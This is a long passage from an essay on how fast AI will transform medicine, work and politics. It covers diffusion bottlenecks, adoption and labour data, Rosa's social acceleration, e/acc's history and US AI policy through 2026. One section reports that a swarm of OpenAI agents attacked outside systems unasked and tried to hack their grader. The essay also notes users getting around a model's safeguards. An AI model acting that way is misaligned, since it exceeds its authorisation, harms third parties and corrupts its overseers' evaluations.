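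Biomarkers can mislead, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers later ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. AI might find better biomarkers, but people would still have to check them against what happens to patients. Records of people whom doctors have followed for decades would help, but they don't include the effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

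Some of Amodei's predictions could not be confirmed directly within his time frame. He suggests that a compressed century might double the human lifespan to about 150. Even if someone took a drug with this effect tomorrow, nobody would reach 150 for decades, and doctors would have to judge the drug by biomarkers in the meantime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In his 2024 essay, that period began only when sufficiently powerful AI arrived. If trials and review keep taking seven years, a drug that AI discovers in December 2026 will reach patients at the end of 2033. Meeting the five-year estimate therefore requires either much faster trials or cures that are already being tested. Ten years is more plausible, at least for some diseases.

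### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI's effects to take decades. They set out their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They divide progress into four stages:

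1. **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as language models.
2. **Innovation** turns those methods into products.
3. **Adoption** is the decision by a person or company to use a product.
4. **Diffusion** includes the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that make the product really useful.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A language model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so someone has to build a product that helps with their actual work. Law firms then have to learn when to trust it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example from medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. American forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades.

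In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect AI capabilities to stall. They think the effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so they don't treat disappointing models as support for their view or impressive ones as a refutation. They also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI first put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But barriers to use can fall quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically instead of having users pick from a menu. Use of thinking models rose dramatically, even though users hadn't learned anything new.

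Other barriers are harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They often find that AI speeds up the parts of an office job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. By Amdahl's law, those slow parts limit how much faster the whole job can get.

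In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask how to reduce these bottlenecks. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They agree that clinical trials will delay AI's cures, but they think the useful work is then to ask, for example, whether simulations could replace some tests and which rules regulators could change.

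They give Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome the obstacles. This is a little unfair, because he spends much of his essay on the obstacles and wants the same reforms to trials. He differs from them mainly on speed. He thinks AI will get around enough of the obstacles in 5 to 10 years, while they think people and organisations will set the pace.

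### Lessons from the electric factory

Electrification is the usual historical comparison. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share didn't reach roughly three-quarters until 1929.

The motors worked well early on, but owners had built their factories around steam engines, which turned long overhead shafts connected by belts to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor. That often meant a new factory, so it made sense to wait until the old one wore out. Productivity in American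 manufacturing rose rapidly only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this comparison well known in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had not raised productivity, and Buteau applies it to AI.

Steam took even longer, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited by the IMF (2025). He found that its gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electricity took about 40 years from Edison's power station to the productivity boom, and computers took about 25, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the American boom of the mid-1990s. If the delay keeps shrinking at the same rate, it would be about 15 years for AI, and the boom would start around 2037, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This is a crude extrapolation from three cases, and the starting dates are debatable, but the estimate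 falls between Amodei's forecast and the "decades" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need, and a company can start using a new model on the day of its release. AI can also do some of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

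### What businesses report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function instead of only the production of goods and services. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it had reached 25.0% by December 2026, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) finds from October's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

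An increase from 18% to 25% in about a year is fast by historical standards. At seven points a year, three-quarters of American businesses would be using AI by about 2034, whereas electric motors needed nearly 30 years to go from 5% of factory power to three-quarters. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because a business counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot for help last week, while a factory that ran mostly on electricity had usually been through a major change.

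AI has affected businesses much less than the adoption figures might suggest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents who used AI said it made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it contributed to their company's profits, the same share as a year earlier (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

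These results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose an employee spends a fifth of the week writing reports and AI makes that twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the employee finishes the week's work only 11% faster. If the reports then wait for a manager who reads at the same speed as before, the company may gain nothing. Narayanan's slides include a similar calculation for the whole economy. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875%.

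AI's clearest economic effect so far comes from building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that this construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies spend about three-quarters of the money on imports. Adding the stock-market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. Furman believes AI is starting to improve productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects and attributes most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to other causes.

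Investors are acting as if AI will pay off much faster than electricity did. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that America will spend an average of 3.6% of GDP a year on data centres and their equipment from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than it spent on electrification or the railways. About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site is computing equipment, which may be obsolete within several years. A railway company could wait decades for customers because its track would still be there. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many of these chips will wear out or become outdated before businesses learn to use them well.

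### Why mathematics was faster

In mathematics, AI went from winning Olympiad gold to proving the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year. Williams notes that others independently verified the proof within days. In 2026, AI also settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Carollo and colleagues cite this result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

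Mathematics avoids nearly all of the limits Amodei lists. An AI can look for a proof without cells, patients or a particle accelerator. If it writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often in minutes. Wrong proofs waste only computing time and don't injure people as wrong drugs would. A correct proof is also complete without hospitals or other institutions having to change how they work.

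The results are therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to reason but weak evidence about how quickly it will change medicine. Many kinds of work can be checked quickly only in part. For example, programmers can test code automatically, but the tests don't show whether customers will like the product. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That result may not last long, since AI is improving quickly, but even an excellent paper about a drug would need a trial to confirm it.

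### Slow benefits and fast risks

Slow diffusion weakens the accelerationist promise of quick cures and changes estimates of how many people die when AI is delayed. Suppose AI already finds 200 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 100. A better model that finds 400 would mostly make the queue longer, though it might also pick better candidates from the queue. Delaying that model by a year would then cause fewer deaths than delaying reforms that let hospitals run more trials. An accelerationist whose main concern is sick people should put at least as much effort into trials as into models.

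Slow adoption also weakens the fear that AI will transform the whole economy overnight. If companies need years to reorganise, governments and workers have more time to respond. They won't have that extra time in every industry, since more than 60% of computing and publishing businesses already use AI, according to Lichtenberg.

Slow diffusion gives much less protection against dangers that arise inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before they sell it, without waiting for customers, trials or new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026 is a problem for that claim. As he describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack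 the program that was grading them. This happened without any business having to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents access to outside systems is already a kind of deployment, and that stronger defences would limit the damage. Both points are reasonable, but that kind of deployment can take minutes.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts their view with the "AI 2027" scenario, in which a company builds superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need a long period of feedback from real use, as self-driving cars did. Mathematics shows that AI can advance very far without such feedback when a computer can check the answers. If AI research is similar, most of the barriers that slow AI's spread through the economy would do little to slow the development of more powerful AI. Both men still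 think outside bottlenecks would limit what such AI could do, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

People who want to do harm can also skip many slow steps. A hospital must show that its software is safe before relying on it, while a criminal can try an AI-written cyberattack as soon as it is written and lose little if it fails. Biological weapons take longer because an attacker has to grow and test real organisms, which takes a terrorist about as long as it takes a drug company.

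## What fast change asks of people within one lifetime

Faster computers haven't changed the basic schedule of a human life. Most people spend about twenty years growing up, a few more training and then about forty working. If a skill learned at 25 has lost its value by 35, the person who learned it has to start again with fewer years left and often with children to support.

### Future shock

The American writer Alvin Toffler made this a popular subject with *Future Shock* (1970). He thought people could suffer the same kind of shock at home as they do when they move abroad, if jobs, products and customs changed too quickly around them. Unlike travellers, they would have no familiar culture to return to. To show how unusual the present was, he divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent roughly 650 of those lifetimes in caves, and most of the goods in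 daily use in 1970 were developed during the 800th.

Toffler's main medical evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored events by how much adjustment they require. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, marriage 50 and a move to a different line of work 36. Rahe followed about 2,700 sailors on three American warships and found that those with more points before a voyage fell ill more often during it. Because pleasant events scored points too, Toffler concluded that change itself could make people ill.

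The correlation was only about 0.12, so life changes accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in illness. Later researchers also found that unwelcome events predict distress much better than welcome ones. People seem to suffer mainly from loss, so a fast change that gives someone a better job may do them no harm. Toffler's evidence therefore gives us reason to ask who loses from rapid change, but it doesn't show that speed itself is harmful.

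### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

Hartmut Rosa's *What Is Social Acceleration?* distinguishes the acceleration of technology, of social change and of the pace of life, because none of them automatically produces the others.

The speedup of technology is the easiest to measure, and hardly anyone disputes the general trend. Rosa cites estimates that data processing became about a million times faster in the twentieth century and communication about ten million times faster.

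Social change is much harder to measure. Rosa borrows the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's idea that the "present" is the period in which past experience is still a good guide to the future. If a father's advice about finding work is useless to his daughter, the present has become shorter than a generation. As possible evidence, Rosa mentions that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took four to reach 50 million connections. But he doesn't think such figures settle the matter, since sociologists disagree about what counts as a fundamental change. The comparison is also poor because 50 million people were a smaller share of the population when the internet arrived.

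The pace of life is the number of things people do or experience in a given time. Faster technology should make it slower, since a task that takes half as long leaves time to spare. Rosa's explanation for why people feel rushed anyway is that the number of tasks has grown faster than the speed of doing them:

$$\text{time needed} = \frac{\text{amount to do}}{\text{speed}}$$

Someone who writes messages twice as fast but has to write three times as many spends one and a half times as long on them. An American study of 2,406 people in 1975 found that owners of washing machines spent four minutes more at home each day than people without them. Car owners similarly tend to travel further rather than spend less time on the road.

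These studies show that people use up the time they save, but it is less clear whether they have less time overall. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, whose research Rosa relies on, found that Americans had gained about five hours of free time a week since 1965, even though they felt busier. *Aceleración social* (Rosa, 2011) also cites a finding that people sleep two hours less than in the nineteenth century, but nobody surveyed sleep reliably then.

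### From one trade per family to several per life

The part of Rosa's theory that matters most for AI compares the speed of change with the length of a human life. *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers* (Rosa 2011) describes three stages. In farming societies, a son usually took over his father's occupation, and a family might keep the same one for centuries. In the industrial age, people chose their own occupation, but generally only once. Now many people have to choose several times. Rosa sees the same pattern in families, which once outlasted their members, then lasted as long as a marriage, and now often end in divorce, followed by remarriage.

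He supports this with an estimate that a college-educated American changes jobs eleven times in forty years. But a nurse who moves to another hospital has changed jobs without needing a new skill. The median American worker had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024, and the American divorce rate has roughly halved since the early 1980s. The long shift from inherited to chosen occupations is well established, but these figures give little sign that work and family life have kept getting less stable in recent decades. Rapid AI progress could still cause the instability Rosa describes.

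Rosa uses "desynchronisation" for what happens when activities that have to fit together run at different speeds. This is close to what asymmetric acceleration means here. A university might revise its courses every five years while employers change what they want every year. The mismatch is easy to find in particular cases, but there is no agreed way to measure it for a whole society.

Rosa answers the accelerationists directly in Torres and Rosa (2021). He objects that the idea of liberation through faster technology is very old and appears in the writings of the Italian Futurists. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, but he has a better objection: modern societies already have to keep growing and speeding up just to maintain their institutions, which burns people out. More speed would then give people more to keep up with instead of freeing them.

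### A trade that takes six years to learn

Suppose learning a trade takes six years and costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost wages, or $240,000 in total. The skill then brings in an extra $20,000 a year for as long as it keeps its value. These figures are invented and leave out interest.

| | Skill lasts 30 years | Skill lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time spent training | 6 years of 36 (17%) | 6 years of 11 (55%) |
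| Total extra earnings | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain or loss after the cost of training | $360,000 gain | $140,000 loss |
| Extra pay needed each year to break even | $8,000 | $48,000 |

A student who knew that the skill would last five years would not train, but students have to decide six years before they find out. If they think the two cases equally likely, training still has an expected gain of $110,000, but half of them will lose $140,000. Students can't spread that risk the way an investor can across a hundred companies, because each has only one career.

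Older workers can have too few working years left to earn back the cost of retraining, even if the new skill never becomes obsolete. Someone who starts retraining at 50 finishes at 56 and retires at 67. Over those 11 years, the new skill would bring in $220,000, which is less than the training cost.

AI might also make training faster. If an AI tutor could teach the trade in one year, training would cost $40,000 and pay for itself in two years. This is a good reply for skills that people learn mostly by studying, but a surgeon also has to operate on patients, and a limited number of patients need each operation.

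Beginners also learn by doing simple paid work, which is often the work that AI takes over first. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that companies see plausible AI output, conclude that they need fewer people and stop hiring beginners, then years later lack experienced staff who understand their systems. The paper synthesizes other research without adding new data, and much of its evidence on coding comes from outdated AI models. The shortage wouldn't matter to companies if AI soon replaced experienced staff too, but it would hurt them if AI progress stalled after they had stopped training people.

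### Why it costs more when many people move at once

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a faster transition may have higher costs. They call this plausible but don't model it. Simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

In a hypothetical trade of 100,000 workers, spread evenly over forty-year careers, 2,500 retire each year. Then demand for their work falls by half, and employers stop hiring.

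| Time for demand to halve | Workers who retire in that time | Workers who must leave mid-career |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50,000 | None |
| 10 years | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 years | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| 1 year | 2,500 | 47,500 |

The trade loses 50,000 jobs in every case. When the loss is spread over twenty years, which is Rosa's generational pace, nobody has to leave, because young people choose other work and older workers retire.

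Now suppose that other trades can take in 2,500 of the displaced workers each year. If demand halves over ten years, 2,500 people leave each year and all of them find work. If it halves over five years, 7,500 leave each year, and by the end 25,000 are waiting for work. It takes another ten years for all of them to find it. Halving the time increases the number of forced moves by half and raises the average wait for displaced workers from nothing to five years.

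This result depends on how quickly employers in other trades can hire. There would be no queue if AI created new jobs as fast as it removed old ones and people could learn them quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues note that some economists cite the "China shock" as an example. Chinese imports eliminated roughly two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, many of them in towns that depended on a single industry. Economists had expected workers to move to other places or industries, but many didn't, and employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed a decade later. The speed of the shock may have contributed to the damage, but the shock was also large and geographically concentrated, so it's unclear from this example how much speed contributed.

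### Young workers in 2026

The best evidence so far on whom AI is hurting comes from American payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that stayed in their data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages.

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This is the study's widely reported 19% figure, which people can easily mistake for an actual fall of 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread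 job losses.

Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. For people who already have jobs, that resembles the gentle case in the table above, but it is much harder on someone who has just finished training for an occupation that has stopped hiring. Graduates who start work in a recession typically earn less for about ten years, and a hiring freeze caused by AI could do similar damage.

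Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Their sample also leaves out new companies, which may hire more young people. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. It also widened from 15% to 19% in about a year. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

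Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was hurting young Canadians. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but nobody can yet say how many.

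### The mathematicians

Mathematics is the clearest case of a skill whose value may have changed while people were still training in it. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, and AI went from winning Olympiad gold to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about a quarter of that time.

In October 2026, three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected it to be harder to get a permanent post.

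According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the students wrote the survey for their own department and it then spread to other universities, so the respondents are not a random sample. Worried people were probably more likely to answer. If they were three times as likely, the true share whose chances had fallen would be about 44% instead of 70%, which is still a lot. The question asked only whether the chance had changed, so a student who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as one who decided to leave.

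DeepTech reports that more than half of those who use AI for research dislike doing so, yet over 60% buy subscriptions with their own money. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month. This fits Rosa's description of people who speed up because they fear falling behind.

Other mathematicians are more cheerful. A reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* talked to more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and many were optimistic about their own work in the near future. But a professor with a permanent job has much less to lose, and the conversations took place before several of the year's biggest results.

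Universities could make the change easier. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that universities should judge applicants by talks, discussion and oral exams, because published papers no longer show what a person can do. They also expect mathematicians to remain valuable for their understanding and judgment. They may be right, but students who spent five years learning to produce publishable theorems will be competing for jobs before most departments have changed how they hire.

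### What accelerationists answer

Optimists often agree that AI will eliminate jobs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They found that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect job losses but disagree about whether displaced workers will find new work without government help, whether a few people will capture the gains, and how much stability is worth.

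Workers have adapted to new technology before, as people often point out in reply to worries about displacement, but fast changes have been harder on them than slow ones. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000 without mass unemployment at the end, and much of the decline happened because farmers' children chose other work. Change came faster for telephone operators, whose work American cities automated between 1920 and 1940. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the next generation of young women took other jobs, but the operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working ten years later, and many who did work earned less.

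Another answer is to enhance people. The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts is probably too far off to help anyone whose job is at risk now. Parents might one day select embryos for intelligence, but a child born in 2027 won't turn 18 until 2045. Until enhancements are cheap, people who can't afford them would also have to compete with people who can.

Faster growth could in principle make society rich enough to compensate everyone who loses from it, which is the strongest answer to concerns about those losses. But job losses hurt people immediately, while AI has so far added little to national income, and governments have to collect the gains before they can share them. Governments have a poor record of compensating people. In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest, extra government benefits replaced only about a tenth of the lost income. Money also can't fully compensate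 someone who valued the work itself, such as a mathematician who wanted to prove theorems.

Compensation would work better if governments arranged it in advance, so that payments started as soon as people lost their jobs. The United States has tried this on a small scale for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If they took a job that paid less, the government paid them half the difference for two years, up to $10,000. That maximum is far less than the $140,000 that the workers whose six years of training lasted only five years would have lost.

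## The movement, its political influence and who sets the pace

People tend to accept a loss more readily if they had a say in the decision that caused it. Few of the people whose work is threatened by AI have had any say in how fast AI develops. In America, a handful of companies, their investors and the White House have mostly set the pace. Some of those investors openly admired effective accelerationism (e/acc).

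### How e/acc spread

The movement grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. In a sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova writes that many of the people in those chats worked for big technology companies and found their employers timid. They used false names so they could complain without getting into trouble at work. Verdon was one of them. He had studied theoretical physics and spent three years on machine learning at a large company. Then he quit, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company, for which he bought $100,000 worth of AI chips. He later said he had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

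Asparouhova thinks this wish explains the appeal of e/acc better than any particular view about AI. After 2016, many Americans blamed technology companies for Donald Trump's election, and people in the industry began to doubt that they were doing good. She sees e/acc as an overdue correction to that gloom.

The movement also had clear opponents. Its name mocks effective altruism, many of whose followers worry about AI, and the open letter of March 2023 gave it a specific proposal to attack. Supporters called anyone who wanted to go slower a "decel". The founders said they did not oppose work on making AI reliable and only wanted the "apocalyptoids" and "the power hungry" to lose. That month the musician Grimes warned them that they were frightening people into demanding regulation.

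By the end of 2023 the movement had attracted Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some of the movement's admirers had added "e/acc" to their names online. That December, Forbes revealed against Verdon's will that he was Beff Jezos.

Critics had a less flattering explanation for this success. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc both give philosophical justifications for what rich technologists wanted to do anyway. She points out that such philosophies rarely lead anyone in Silicon Valley to conclude that they should be less rich. This probably helps explain why investors liked e/acc, but it explains less well why engineers started it, since one of them was living with his parents and repaying a loan and had no fortune to defend. People can also profit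 from true beliefs, so a financial motive doesn't show that e/acc is wrong.

By 2026 the label had largely disappeared from X (formerly Twitter) and from popular technology podcasts, although Verdon still argued for the ideas in interviews. For most of 2025, however, the American government had met the movement's main practical demand, that governments leave AI alone. Supporting AI also no longer set anyone apart once nearly every technology company was building it.

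### Investors back Trump

In October 2023 President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Its summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, mentions safety, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. Accelerationists were most annoyed by the requirement that companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share their safety test results.

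Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced in July 2024 that they would support Trump. They said they would back any candidate who helped "little tech", meaning start-ups rather than giants. Mike Masnick recounts in Techdirt that they had discussed AI with Trump over a three-hour dinner, and that on their podcast they read out his platform's promise to repeal Biden's order. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would.

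Masnick doubts that policy was their real motive. He notes that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which is not a "little tech" company, and that the two men seemed most offended that Biden would not meet them.

Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. That July he published a plan for winning the "AI race", summarised in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). He also signed three orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI and keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his chief adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also joined the White House.

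The evidence connects American policy to a few investors, one of whom admired e/acc, but it doesn't show that the movement wrote the policy. Horowitz's story even suggests that Trump rejected the e/acc view, since Trump called AI scary and wanted to hurry because of China. People who have never heard of Verdon often make this argument about rivals. Republicans also had ordinary reasons to repeal a Democratic president's regulations.

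### State laws and campaign money

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the states began writing their own. New York and California passed laws on frontier models, and Colorado passed one on discrimination by algorithms. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state ones.

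Companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of state rules, especially small companies without many lawyers. The draft bill would replace these with one set. The ten-year ban would have overridden the states' rules without replacing them.

The industry also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted light regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done badly while groups campaigning for AI safety had done well.

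It is less clear how much voters were thinking about AI. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), wrote that anger over data centres and fear of AI had helped the Democrats. Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's judgment seems safer, because a party that wins nearly everywhere usually does so for several reasons. Anger about a data centre is also often about electricity bills, and a voter can want cheaper power without having an opinion on how fast models should improve.

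Opposition to AI did not follow party lines, though. By June 2026 Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021, was a leading voice in what Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) describes as a revolt within Trump's own coalition. Even so, five weeks before the election, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went to the White House to endorse the president's "Super Intelligence" agenda, despite polls showing opposition to AI in both parties (Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026)).

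### The White House starts vetting models

By then the administration had changed its own policy, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos was so good at finding flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and governments that the company at first refused to release it publicly.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 asking companies to let officials examine their most advanced models before release. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). On paper, the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), asks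 less of companies than the order Trump had repealed.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations | Those the National Security Agency judges to have advanced cyber abilities, using classified tests |
| What companies do | They must report the training and share safety test results | They may give officials access for up to 30 days before wider release |
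| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order rules out compulsory licences |
| Main subjects | Safety, privacy, discrimination, jobs and more | Mostly cybersecurity |

Journalists disagreed about what the order meant. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a fundamental change, while Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stressed that it made no safety tests compulsory. Insurance Journal's reading fits the text better, but the order's wording mattered less within two weeks. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had told it to stop all foreigners from using its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.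 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the instruction unprecedented.

The department did this with export controls, laws meant mainly to keep weapons and sensitive goods from foreign rivals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written case for the decision. After that, a company deciding whether to volunteer for a review knew that officials could take its best product off the market with a letter. Masnick cites reports that the administration was furious with Meta, the one frontier company still refusing to let officials review its models.

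Officials met AI executives on 4 August to discuss the new AI review system. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) describes the system as a reversal for an administration that had refused to hinder innovation. The officials settled the details that month but had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

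Accelerationists had reason to feel let down. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the movement's favourite insult, "decel", to the man its admirers had supported. But critics made this point more loudly than the investors did. In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of trying to hold back big models. In late June 2026, when the government was actually doing so, Masnick could find no comment from either of them. He concludes that they only ever wanted access to power. They may also have thought private calls worked better than public complaints, since calls from people like them had just helped to weaken an order.

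### Did anyone agree to this speed?

Critics of accelerationism often say it is undemocratic. They put this in several ways, but the argument underneath has four steps:

1. When a technology changes very fast, it settles important questions before the public can consider them.
2. The people who set the speed profit from it.
3. Nobody should impose serious risks on others for profit without their agreement.
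4. So the speed of AI needs public consent.

The first step is largely true. Americans voted in national elections in November 2024 and November 2026, and no one voting in 2024 could have had an opinion about Mythos. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubled every three or four months between those elections, it grew by a factor of 64 to 256.

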